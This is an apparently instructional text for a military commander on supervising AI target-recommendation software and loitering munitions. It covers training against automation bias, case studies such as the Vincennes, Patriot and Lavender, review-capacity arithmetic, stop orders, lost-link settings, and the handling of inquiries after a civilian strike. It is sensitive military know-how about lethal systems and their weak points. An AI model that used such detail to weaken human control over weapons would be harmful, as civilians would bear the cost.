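The course aims to teach operators to adjust their trust in the system to the situation. Its content probably matters more than its length. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues suggests that people can manage an imperfect aid if they know beforehand how and why it fails. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching operators how reliable the system is, what causes its errors and which situations make them more likely. For the brigade, an hour spent on trucks the software has misidentified in low sun would probably be more useful than an hour on how neural networks learn.

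### Arguing against the recommendation

A recent doctoral dissertation on military cyber intelligence describes an experiment with 156 participants. The experiment tested three prompts meant to make people consider alternatives and compared them with no prompt. Adversarial questioning, in which people challenge the AI's conclusion, was the most effective. It raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points and helped most when the information was ambiguous.

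The effect is very large for such a simple measure, and a commander should not expect it in her own headquarters until other researchers have repeated the experiment. The experiment also used intelligence analysis tasks, which usually allow more time than a strike on a moving vehicle. The method suits a target list that staff prepare a day ahead, but an operator with ten seconds has time for one question at most, such as what he would expect to see if the vehicle were a farmer's truck.

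Heng makes a similar proposal for governments that use AI when deciding whether to go to war. He wants officials to learn about AI, routinely challenge group assumptions, and work in institutions that keep an audit trail. His article sets out questions for research and does not test whether these measures change decisions.

### Practice under an expert's eye

The most realistic trial of a training method used soldiers from a working Patriot unit. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes how his team and the Army's air defence school gave them "deliberate practice", in which they worked through chosen problems while an expert watched, corrected them and made them try again. He reports positive results but gives no figures, so the article doesn't show how much the soldiers' decisions improved. Patriot units later gained access to the extra training equipment,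 but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

A review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training in general. It concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training may still reduce the bias, since the participants who had seen an alarm fail made fewer errors of one kind. But the review is a good reason not to assume that a certified operator, or a second officer at the screen, will catch the next mistake.

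### A programme for the brigade

The brigade can start with recorded video from its own road, a simulator and an operator experienced enough to teach.

In exercises with planted errors, the instructor mixes correct recommendations with several kinds of mistake, such as a market truck labelled as a carrier, an ambulance the software has not recognised, or a boundary that does not match the written order. The exercises should also include vehicles that look military but are correctly labelled as civilian, to catch operators who reject good advice. The errors have to keep changing. Hawley and colleagues warn that once a surprise becomes a regular part of the course, trainees treat it as one more known fault and stop expecting others. The instructor should review the decisions with trainees straight afterwards, because playing through a scenario without feedback teaches little.

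Some training sessions should be dull, with few errors to find. On the valley road between one and four in the morning, only about 3 per cent of recommendations are wrong, whereas a session in which one in five is wrong keeps everyone alert. An operator should therefore sometimes spend three hours on 100 recommendations, with three errors hidden among them and radio calls interrupting him. The instructor should do this only on a simulator, because a false target planted in a live feed could lead to a real strike.

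Whole crews also need to practise together. In one exercise, the commander could give an order as ambiguous as the one that led to the destruction of the F/A-18. Before carrying it out, the operators would have to tell her what the munitions will do.

**Practice without the system.** People who supervise a machine for a long time can lose the skill they need to correct it. According to Hawley, they become slower to notice problems and to step in, and airlines have seen this in pilots who rely too much on automatic flight controls. A beginner may never acquire the skill if the software always picks out the vehicles for him. Operators should therefore regularly identify vehicles from unlabelled video, and the instructor should keep their scores. An operator who once recognised nine carriers in ten unaided and now recognises six is much less able to catch the software's mistakes.

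Hawley and colleagues leave open whether beginners must first learn on less automated equipment. Starting new operators on unlabelled video takes very few of the brigade's resources, so the brigade can reasonably do it before that question is answered.

**Retraining after software changes.** After the shootdowns, engineers gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. Hawley's team found, to its mild surprise, that design improvements like this one required more training because they changed how crews had to work. An update to the brigade's munitions could mislead the most experienced operators most. They may have learned to doubt the software in low sun, where the new version is now right, and to trust it in dust, where it has become worse. Before using the new version on operations, operators should work through examples of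 its errors and retake the relevant part of the test.

CSET recommends formal examinations for people involved in lethal operations and regular certification for their units. The brigade's test could present 40 recommendations, eight of them wrong. To pass, an operator must reject at least seven of the eight and accept at least 28 of the 32 correct ones. The second requirement prevents operators from passing by rejecting everything.

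Eight errors are too few to judge an operator reliably. An operator who misses one error in five would reject at least seven of the eight about half the time. If the instructor combines results from several sessions until the operator has faced 40 errors, and allows up to five misses, the same operator would pass only about one time in six.

Failing a test must also have consequences for an operator. Israeli Patriot operators took regular practical examinations, and anyone who failed automatically lost their place on alert duty. If half of a brigade commander's operators fail during a war, she should launch fewer munitions, or use them only in ways that the qualified operators can supervise, rather than lower the pass mark, as she will be tempted to do. She should also try to keep the qualified operators in their jobs. Hawley found that the US Army's routine transfers moved Patriot crews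 on before they had become proficient.

### When training cannot solve the problem

Even the best training might not have stopped the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, because they had a minute to decide, their screen showed a missile, and the aircraft did not reply. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other military accidents to the way armed forces develop and buy software. One of these accidents is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. If a force treats every such accident as a failure of training, it may retrain crews without fixing the software.

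Hawley accepts much of this objection. The general who asked for his investigation described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job, and that expecting people to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. The Army changed its training after 2003, adding similar incidents and teaching crews to query the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

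A commander can use the results of exercises to judge whether operators need more training, or whether they need more time or a clearer picture, which training cannot provide. If one operator misses errors that his colleagues catch, he needs more practice. If nearly all the qualified operators miss the same error, the commander should suspect the image, the screen layout or the time they have. She can test whether time is the problem by running the exercise again with twenty seconds instead of eight. If the operators then catch the error, she needs to slow the launches, narrow the area or choose another weapon rather than rely on more lessons. Some systems are too unreliable for these changes to help. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that an aid that is right less than 75 per cent of the time is worse than no aid.

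The commander should run this trial before the first operational launch and keep the results. Once she has seen her best operators fail with eight seconds to decide, she can hardly claim that eight seconds of human review was an adequate precaution.

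## During use: checking recommendations and stopping the system

Once the munitions are in the air, the brigade commander depends on what other people tell her. Her operators watch the video, her intelligence officer follows the traffic reports, and the software holds measurements that perhaps nobody is looking at. She can't monitor all of this herself, but she can decide beforehand what appears on the screens, who checks it and which facts must reach her, and these decisions matter even when every sensor works.

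### Correct data and a wrong report on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, even though the ship's sensors were working. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor until the missiles hit it. But the crew told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

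The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14. A few minutes after it took off, an operator picked up an electronic signal that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The airliner was not sending it. The operator had pointed his query at the airfield, and the equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground. The signal never came again, but the crew had entered the aircraft as an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

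Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, and by the end he was shouting. The readout at his own console would have shown that it was climbing. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought the most likely explanation was fatigue, stress and expectation, since a man convinced that he is watching an attack may reject data that don't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same readout in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew and considered reliable. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and relied on the adviser. His large display could not show altitude in real time, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision.

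In the account described earlier, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that Aegis identified a civilian airliner. But the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1988 that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had advertised that it could. The system did have the aircraft's altitude and course, which could have led a person to doubt the crew's identification. The crew therefore passed on a false report that nobody compared with the data, rather than overruling good advice from the system.

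Two nearby frigates could also have contradicted it. Their radars showed the aircraft level or climbing, according to officials in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. The captain had tactical command of both frigates, but he could hardly have thought to ask them in the last minute, so asking would have had to be someone's standing task.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman thought the report probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. He still wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. He also wanted an adviser to confirm or reject any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire, a measure the brigade can adopt without buying anything.

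### One recommendation, from camera to decision

Suppose at 7.42 on a market morning, the brigade's software labels a truck near the second bridge a military supply vehicle, with a score of 91 per cent. The commander requires an operator to approve each strike on a truck.

The operator first needs to know which camera took the image and when, not just when the recommendation reached him. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck travels about 2.7 kilometres in four minutes, so he can't tell from a four-minute-old picture who is standing beside it now. The screen should show the image's age and withdraw the recommendation once that age passes a limit the commander has set. It should also show that every item of data belongs to this truck, because a signal from the vehicle behind it would be as misleading as the F-14 signal was.

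He then needs to see the score and the evidence against the label. For example, the truck may have come from the village rather than the ammunition depot, the sun may be low, or he may have rejected a similar truck yesterday. If the software reports no protected sites nearby, it should also show whether it searched a current list or had no list to search. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects AI to leave commanders and staffs with less information to assemble and more uncertainty to judge. They can't judge that uncertainty if the screen shows only one number. The brigade probably can't redesign its screens during a campaign, but a staff officer can write the missing facts on a board beside the screens.

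If the display allows it, the operator should look at the image and note his own answer before he opens the label. He should then check the answer against a source that could be right even if the software is wrong. A second program trained on the same pictures is a poor choice, as is a colleague who has already heard the label. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached that view independently.

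A second drone could photograph the truck from another angle. The operator can compare the two images while the intelligence officer checks whether this truck was among those that left the depot. The officer's check matters more in law, because a picture of a truck seldom shows whether the enemy is using it. If both checks support the label, the operator may approve the strike within the commander's limits, but someone must look at the road again immediately before the munition dives.

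Most recommendations should never reach the brigade commander. Her staff should tell her at once if:

- two sources disagree and the operator can't settle the matter;
- civilians appear where the plan had none;
- an important target lies outside the operating limits;
- reviewers are falling behind or skipping a check;
- the share of wrong recommendations rises noticeably;
- a camera, a radio link or the software fails.

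Each message should separate what someone saw from what they concluded. "Truck at second bridge, image four minutes old, labelled military, no second source" gives the commander a reason to ask for another look, while "Enemy supply truck at second bridge" does not. The adviser on the Vincennes presented a conclusion as fact when he told his captain that the aircraft had turned to attack.

### What a twenty-second check could find

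According to some press reports, the people who were supposed to check the recommendations of Israel's Lavender system hardly did so. *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (Longreads, 2024), an extract from Yuval Abraham's investigation, says that early in the war officers had sweeping permission to adopt the software's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure that it was a man. Fortune (2024) summarised the investigation's further claims that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, that the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point, and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate at identifying militants.

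The Israeli military denied using AI to designate people as targets, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A few days later, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender's use in collecting and analysing information before operations, according to UPI (2024). In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the military also says that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

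Outsiders can't fully settle the dispute, because Abraham's sources are unnamed and Fortune could not verify what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems. Without the records, outsiders can't tell how common 20-second checks were, how anyone measured the 90 per cent, or whether analysts followed the rule on independent examination. Officers could have ignored the rule even if it existed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, because in both the machine has a first look. It is still unclear whether people then analyse and vet the targets before passing them to the strike team.

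If the reported check was typical, what officers checked was a bigger problem than how long they took. Suppose one in ten names on a list of 37,000 was wrong, or about 3,700 names. An officer who asks only whether the person is a man can find the errors that involve women, but he will approve every man whom the software has wrongly marked as a militant, even if he spends ten minutes on that question.

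Examining each name properly requires enough analysts. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 in about 206 hours, but at an hour each, a hundred analysts working twelve hours a day would need about a month. According to The Conversation, an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer had earlier told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". If a headquarters cannot review every target, it is producing targets faster than it can lawfully use them.

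### How many recommendations three people can check

A commander can estimate her headquarters' capacity to check recommendations before the operation. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose the brigade's software monitors the whole valley and produces sixty recommendations an hour, six of them wrong. Three reviewers have 180 working minutes between them each hour, so they can spend three minutes on each recommendation. At that pace they catch 40 per cent of the errors and miss 3.6 an hour. If the commander caps the flow at thirty recommendations an hour, three are wrong and the reviewers can spend six minutes on each recommendation. They then catch 80 per cent of the errors and miss 0.6 an hour.

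| Per hour (invented rates) | Sixty, three reviewers | Thirty, three reviewers | Sixty, six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each recommendation | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations received | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Correct recommendations approved | 54 | 27 | 54 |
| Wrong share of approvals | 6% | 2% | 2% |

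Halving the number of recommendations would by itself have reduced the wrong approvals from 3.6 to 1.8. The rest of the improvement depends on reviewers using the extra three minutes to consult another source. The brigade should take its catch rates from its own exercises, since more time may help less than it does here. The table also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, though in practice they sometimes will.

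Over a six-hour shift, the cap cuts wrong approvals from about 22 to about four. Some of those four would be wrecks or decoys, but four may still be far too many beside a market. Approval at this stage should therefore put a vehicle on a list for one more check, not send a munition at it.

According to the table, the brigade loses 27 correct recommendations an hour, or nine for every wrong approval it avoids. The cap may lead to the deaths of civilians as well as soldiers if those trucks are carrying shells to guns that are firing on a town, but it does little harm if most of them are driving home empty. The commander has to ask her intelligence officer which is closer to the truth, and the answer may change from day to day.

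Doubling the number of reviewers keeps all 54 correct recommendations and lets 1.2 wrong ones pass. That is the better choice if the commander has three more qualified people, but in a war she often won't. Untrained clerks would not achieve the results in the last column.

She could also divide the reviewers' time unequally, without discarding any recommendations. Suppose that 30 of the recommendations are tanks and carriers, with one error among them, and 30 are trucks, with five. The one error is an ambulance mistaken for an armoured carrier. The reviewers spend one minute on each armoured vehicle and five on each truck. If they catch 10 per cent of errors in one minute and 70 per cent in five, 2.4 wrong recommendations pass review, compared with 3.6 when every vehicle gets three minutes. But the ambulance will probably be among them, so vehicles that resemble protected ones belong in the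 five-minute group.

If the commander does cap reviews at thirty an hour, someone has to choose which thirty reports to review. Taking the first thirty favours whatever the software reports early in the hour, and taking those with the highest scores is risky because a score can stay high in conditions the software was never tested in. The staff could give priority to the stretches of road where they have a second source of information.

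The other thirty must lapse rather than queue. With sixty arriving and thirty reviewed each hour, the queue would contain sixty recommendations after two hours, and a new one would wait another two hours. By then the truck would have moved. Bursts need a limit as well. If a convoy produces twenty recommendations in ten minutes, the reviewers have a minute and a half for each, even if the hourly total stays under thirty. A limit of five in any ten minutes would preserve the six minutes per recommendation that the commander was counting on.

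### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious remedy is to have two people check every recommendation. If each independently caught 40 per cent of the errors, the pair would catch 64 per cent. Skitka tested whether pairs do better in a second experiment with the simulated flights and fallible computer aid described earlier. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs of pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to represent a real co-pilot's other work.

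In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The pairs missed about as many of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed about as many of its wrong instructions. Across all groups, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, nor did telling students beforehand that they must verify. Students taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, against 3.84 with ordinary training) but missed as many unannounced events.

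Skitka cites earlier research that gave her reason to expect this. In it, people who shared the task of spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people who did it alone, apparently because each left some of the effort to the others. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias in two-person pilot crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

These results are evidence against seating a second operator beside the first to catch what the first one misses. They are weaker evidence against using a second reviewer who has no other work and decides before he knows the first reviewer's answer, because Skitka did not test that arrangement. The brigade could try it by having one reviewer judge the image without its label while the other looks only at where the truck had come from. The commander would have to accept slower decisions and more rejections.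 She should also check that the reviewers have enough time, because three people who review sixty recommendations twice in an hour have only ninety seconds for each look.

### Cues for events that a commander misses

Another remedy is a display that alerts people when they overlook something. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes one built for a simulated command centre. Twenty-five volunteers, most of them students in military training, each played a mission commander protecting a convoy with the help of three drones. A camera tracked where they looked on the main map. If a drone was destroyed, or the convoy entered a threatened area, and the commander did not look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds, a message appeared or a box flashed.

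Each participant ran one mission with the cues and one without. Average scores, which depended mostly on how much damage the convoy took, were higher with the cues. But the improvement was clear only among participants who had done the run without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that practice explains part of this. The cues may help about as much as one extra run does, or they may help only people who already know the task, but the experiment is too small to show which.

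The cues did not significantly shorten the time participants took to make their first decision after an interruption. Afterwards, 88 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues regard that as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but it also makes it harder to know how they worked. A commander would want a warning about civilians to be easier to notice.

For the brigade, the larger limitation is that the cues pointed only to events the simulation had already registered. They could help an officer who has overlooked a lost link or a munition near its boundary, but not one who has missed that the software labelled a market truck as a carrier, because the software would not register that error as an event. Jei and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, in which people did better when a display highlighted only the most relevant things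 in a scene than when it highlighted every person and vehicle. The brigade can apply that finding without an eye tracker by switching off alerts that nobody needs to act on.

### How to recognise rubber-stamping

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance on a system erodes a user's ability to control it meaningfully. To a commander, a unit where this has happened looks efficient, because few recommendations are waiting for review and everyone has signed off.

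The approval rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it is hard to interpret. With the invented rates used above, where one recommendation in ten is wrong, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of errors approve 96 per cent of recommendations, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent approve 92 per cent. A commander could hardly tell the two apart from a day's figures. A long unbroken run of approvals is more informative. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors would approve sixty recommendations in a row only about once in 150 runs of sixty, and even one who catches 40 per cent would do so only about once in twelve.

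It also helps to compare an operator's approval rates at night and on a market morning, when far more of the alerts are wrong. A careful operator should approve a much smaller share in the morning, so one who approves 95 per cent both times is probably not looking at the trucks.

Before using review times to judge whether recommendations were properly checked, a staff officer should time himself doing the full check. If he takes 40 seconds to open the second source and compare the images, a reviewer who approves a recommendation after ten seconds can't have done that step. The commander should ask for the shortest times rather than the average, because an average can hide rushed approvals. A reviewer who spends five seconds on half of the recommendations and nearly six minutes on the other half averages three minutes. She should also ask how review times change as the queue grows.

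A long review time is weak evidence that a reviewer checked a recommendation carefully, because he may have left a picture open while he answered the radio. In the experiment by Jei and colleagues, participants who looked longer and more often at the critical parts of the screen tended to score worse, perhaps because their missions were already going badly. A record of which sources the reviewer opened is better evidence than review time or gaze data.

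An operator's own account of his decision may not be reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An honest operator may therefore report seeing crates under a tarpaulin when there were none, because he would expect a supply truck to carry them. The commander should have somebody ask the operator what he saw soon after the decision and compare his answer with the image. She can also ask how operators see their job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

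The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some. During a campaign, each reviewer could spend ten minutes of a shift checking recorded recommendations, some with planted errors, at a terminal not connected to the munitions. The staff already know the right answers, so they can count the errors he catches. As with the training tests, they should pool several sessions before judging one person, but they can judge the whole team sooner. CSET's advice to share performance figures with data scientists and operations analysts is sensible for units without anyone who can do these calculations.

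A reviewer may also perform better in tests than in real use. The staff can check for this by giving a sample of the recommendations the reviewer approved last week to a second person who doesn't know what the first decided. If the second person rejects many of them, the commander should find out why, since either reviewer could be wrong.

A commander who finds operators rubber-stamping the system's recommendations should first slow the flow of recommendations or suspend approvals. If the whole shift is doing it, the cause is probably the queue, the screen or pressure for results, and replacing the operators would not fix it.

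### Watching a weapon that attacks by itself

When the munitions attack tanks without approval, the operator's task changes from permitting strikes to preventing wrong ones. Navies call a similar arrangement command by negation, and the captain of the Vincennes used it with his officers. Subordinates act on their own judgement unless the commander objects, so his silence counts as permission. This works only if the person supervising is watching and would know when to object.

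The first thing to check is whether the operator has enough time to stop the attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a munition dives for twelve seconds and can break off until three seconds before impact. The operator has nine seconds. If he needs four to notice a civilian car, three to decide and one for the order to take effect, he has a second to spare. But if he is watching four video feeds and takes eight seconds to notice the car, he is too late. A cue like the one in *Eyes on the Mission*, which appears after a three-second delay, would use up a third of his time.

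The commander could have the munition circle for 20 seconds after it selects a target, and sound an alert when it starts to circle. That raises the available time from nine seconds to 29. The tank may drive under trees during the delay, so she has to decide whether letting some tanks escape is acceptable. She might reasonably skip the delay on an empty road at three in the morning, but not at an hour when farmers could be setting out.

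Alerts should sound only for events that may require someone to act, such as a selected target, a person near it, a munition close to its boundary or a weakening link. But the absence of an alert doesn't show that the road is clear, so one operator should have no task except to watch for people and vehicles that should not be there, without waiting for the software to point them out. Skitka's study, in which co-pilots also had to do arithmetic, is a reason not to give that operator other work, even if the work is useful.

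The stop order must have only one meaning. The Patriot officer who asked for launchers to be "ready" did not expect a launch, and "hold" could also be ambiguous if some operators think it allows a munition already diving to finish its attack. The brigade could use "stop" for every munition at once and "stop two" for the second one only. On either order, the munitions it covers should abandon any dive, climb away and start no new attack. The order should take effect without anyone having to give a reason.

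The operator also has to know that the order arrived. His screen may show only that he sent it, so he needs an acknowledgement from the munition. Before each munition reaches the road, he should send it a test stop and watch it respond. A munition that fails the test doesn't go on to the valley. If a munition later stops acknowledging orders, the operator should treat the link as lost and warn anyone who might be in its path.

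### When communications fail

A "lost link" can mean several things, and the munition needs an instruction for each of them before launch.

| What fails | What the operator can still do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the munition | Send a stop order | The operator stops it, unless another drone shows him the target area |
| Orders to the munition | Watch | The munition starts no new attack and breaks off any dive that it still can |
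| Both | Nothing | The same, without anyone watching |
| Satellite navigation | Watch and send orders | The munition stops attacking, because it may no longer know where its boundary is |

Under the sample order, a munition that loses its link is to come down in a marked field. If it has also lost navigation, it may not find the field. The brigade should know before launch whether the munition can make its warhead safe by itself, and where it would probably fall.

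The munition can detect a lost link only when a regular signal stops arriving, so somebody has to choose how long it waits before reacting. In a valley, hills may block the signal for a few seconds at a time. If the munition flew home after every such gap, it would rarely finish a search. If it waited two minutes before reacting, it could attack during that time with no one able to stop it. The commander can avoid this choice by setting two times. The munition stops attacking after a second or two without the signal, but keeps flying for a minute in case the link returns. If the link returns, the munition should not resume an attack on a target it selected before the gap, since the operator has not seen what happened in between.

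An enemy who discovers these settings can protect a convoy by jamming signals along the road. Because this is a real military disadvantage, the commander may be tempted to let the munitions continue without a link. Under Miller's test for lost contact, she could justify that only on the empty upper road at night. In all other cases, she needs a fallback that jamming doesn't affect, such as artillery with an observer who can see the road.

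If a munition disappears from the screen and never reconnects, the staff should record it as unaccounted for, not as safely down. The commander should have someone look for it and send a drone over the area where it could have struck. Until they know where it went, they should treat any explosion the villagers report from that morning as possibly caused by the munition.

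## After a suspected violation: records, inquiry and discipline

At 7.52 one morning, a village headman telephones the brigade to report that an explosion has hit a bus near the second bridge and killed eleven passengers. The brigade's log shows that an operator approved a strike there a few minutes earlier, on what the software had labelled an armoured carrier. The commander can't yet tell whether the software misidentified the bus, the operator failed to look, somebody gave a bad order, or somebody meant to hit it. She has to act before she knows, and in an order that keeps it possible to find out. She stops or restricts the system, preserves the records and reports upward. An inquiry then looks for the cause, and the brigade corrects it before anyone decides whom to discipline or refer for prosecution.

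### The first hour

She should stop every munition that could share the fault, which at 7.52 means all of them. She can narrow the stop once she knows more. If one operator ignored his screen, the other crews can resume, but if the software misreads buses, every unit with that version needs to be told the same day. In the meantime, troops who relied on the munitions will need artillery or another weapon. She should attend to the wounded before the paperwork. The law requires her to take all possible measures to collect and care for them, including civilians, without delay.

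Some records disappear within hours. Video recorders overwrite old footage, and a technician who restarts a terminal or installs a quick repair may erase the settings that caused the strike. The munition destroyed its own memory on impact, so only the data it transmitted survive. Someone from outside the shift should copy everything before anyone else touches the equipment, and compute a hash for each file. A hash is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters its contents. The brigade should also photograph the wreck and take witnesses' names.

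The operators should each write down what they saw before they compare memories. If the commander already suspects one of them of an offence, American military law requires her to tell him so, and to tell him that he may stay silent, before she questions him.

### Records that separate the possible causes

Investigators can use only what the system kept, so the brigade has to arrange these records before the first launch.

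| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Software version, target profile and settings | Whether the unit used what the testers tested, and whether the limits in the munition matched the order |
| Inputs, with the time of each image | Whether anyone could have recognised a bus |
| Recommendation and score | How the software classified those inputs |
| Recording of the operator's screen | What he could see, which may be less than the system held |
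| Time taken, and which sources he opened | Whether he did the required check, and whether he had time for it |
| Approvals, refusals, overrides and disabled alerts, under individual logins | Who did what |
| Orders and messages | Whether somebody told him to hurry or to skip a step |

If the saved image plainly shows a bus, the software made an error. The operator, whose job was to catch such errors, may have made one too, depending on whether the screen showed him the bus and he had time to look. If the picture was too poor for anyone to judge, or the queue left him no time, the fault may lie with whoever accepted such pictures or set the pace. Deliberate misuse tends to involve extra steps, such as enlarging the picture of the passengers before approving, typing a new label over the software's, or switching off an alert just before the strike.

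Engineers can feed the saved inputs to the same version of the software. If it labels the bus a carrier again, they have reproduced the fault and can look for its cause. If it doesn't, the saved inputs may be incomplete, or the software may not give the same result every time, so one correct result doesn't rule out a software fault.

Individual logins are easy to neglect. If the whole shift shares one password, the log will record that somebody approved a strike after six seconds, but nobody will be able to prove who it was.

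### When the incident must go up the chain

For American forces, the rule is in Directive 2311.01 on the Defense Department's law of war programme. In *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, VanLandingham (2022) traces the directive to 1974, when the department responded to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam, including the My Lai massacre. The present version dates from 2 July 2020. The department's general counsel still listed that version in *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* on 1 August 2026, but anyone relying on it should check for a later one.

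The directive requires a report when a unit commander or other responsible official determines, from credible information, that an incident may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. Information is credible if a reasonable commander would find it accurate enough to justify looking further. The commander considers how reliable the source is and whether anything supports or contradicts it. Here, the headman's call matches a strike in the brigade's own log, and a drone picture of the burnt bus would establish that civilians died.

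The deaths alone don't establish a potential violation, but the operator may not have done everything feasible to verify the target. The commander can't yet rule that out, so she should report the incident. Her message might read: "Strike at 7.46 near second bridge, logged as carrier. Village reports bus hit, eleven dead. All munitions stopped. Cause unknown." If she writes "malfunction" instead of "cause unknown", her superiors may assume a cause that nobody has tested.

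An earlier version of the directive, as quoted by the DoD Inspector General, covered any "possible, suspected, or alleged violation" for which there was credible information. The 2020 wording gives more weight to a commander's determination, even though that commander may have written the order under suspicion. The directive reduces the risk from this conflict of interest by also letting people report through a military lawyer, the military police or an inspector general. A brigade can reduce it further with a standing order to report within an hour every civilian death and every strike outside the limits, whoever seems to be at fault.

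Reporting can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that U.S. Africa Command still used an outdated definition of a reportable incident, and so might not learn of every allegation. The inspector general found that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had left law-of-war reporting out of its exercises. The brigade could practice such reporting by rehearsing how to handle a call from a headman that comes in at shift change, in a language the duty officer does not speak.

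### The inquiry and the correction

The brigade commander set the operating limits and accepted the software, so she should not run the inquiry or choose one of her own officers to do it. Higher headquarters should appoint somebody from outside her chain of command. The investigator will need the manufacturer's engineers to read the data, but they also have an interest in the outcome, so somebody independent should repeat their tests.

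Finding out what went wrong can conflict with disciplining those responsible. An operator who admits that his whole shift skips the second picture gives engineers and commanders information they need, but he may also be confessing to an offence. Air forces commonly handle this by keeping the safety investigation separate from the disciplinary one and restricting the use of what witnesses tell safety investigators. A brigade can do the same if its own law allows it. Where evidence suggests a serious crime, the military police should take over the interviews, because a commander's well-meant questions can spoil a prosecution.

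Commanders shouldn't wait for disciplinary proceedings to end before correcting a fault. If the software mistakes dusty buses for carriers, the commander can exclude daylight attacks that afternoon, while a court martial might take a year. The repaired version must pass tests on buses it has not seen before, since engineers can easily make it recognise one picture. If the inquiry finds that the queue was the problem, the commander shouldn't resume the old pace just because the software is new.

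### Discipline short of war crimes

Most failures with these systems will be careless rather than criminal under international law, but national military law covers many of them. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes disobedience of lawful orders and dereliction of duty. A person is derelict if he knew, or reasonably should have known, of a duty and failed to perform it, whether on purpose, through negligence, or through inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. The Manual for Courts-Martial excludes ineptitude, giving the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify. An operator who studies the image as ordered and honestly mistakes a bus for a personnel carrier is in much the same position.

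For punishment to be fair, the commander must have made the duty clear and possible beforehand.

| Conduct | What she must have ordered or arranged | A defence that should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking outside the operating limits | Limits in figures, which the operator repeated in his own words | His screen showed the wrong boundary |
| Approving without checking | Which sources to open, with time to open them | Recommendations arrived faster than anyone could check them, and he had no authority to let them lapse |
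| Disabling a safeguard | A list of functions nobody may switch off, and who can grant an exception | The alert sounded constantly, and his superiors knew that every shift muted it |
| Neglecting supervision | A named officer who reads the approval times each day | Nobody gave him access to the log |

Disabling a safeguard usually deserves the harshest response, because it is deliberate and endangers people on every later strike. But the response should also depend on motive. An operator who mutes a broken alarm so that he can hear the radio should be treated differently from one who turns off the civilian warning to improve his numbers. Making false log entries is a separate offence, and it also ruins the inquiry.

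A commander can respond with counselling, retraining, removal from duties involving the munitions, a reprimand, a minor punishment without trial or a court martial. If the evidence points to a war crime, a reprimand is not enough, and command responsibility requires her to refer the case to the authorities who can prosecute it.

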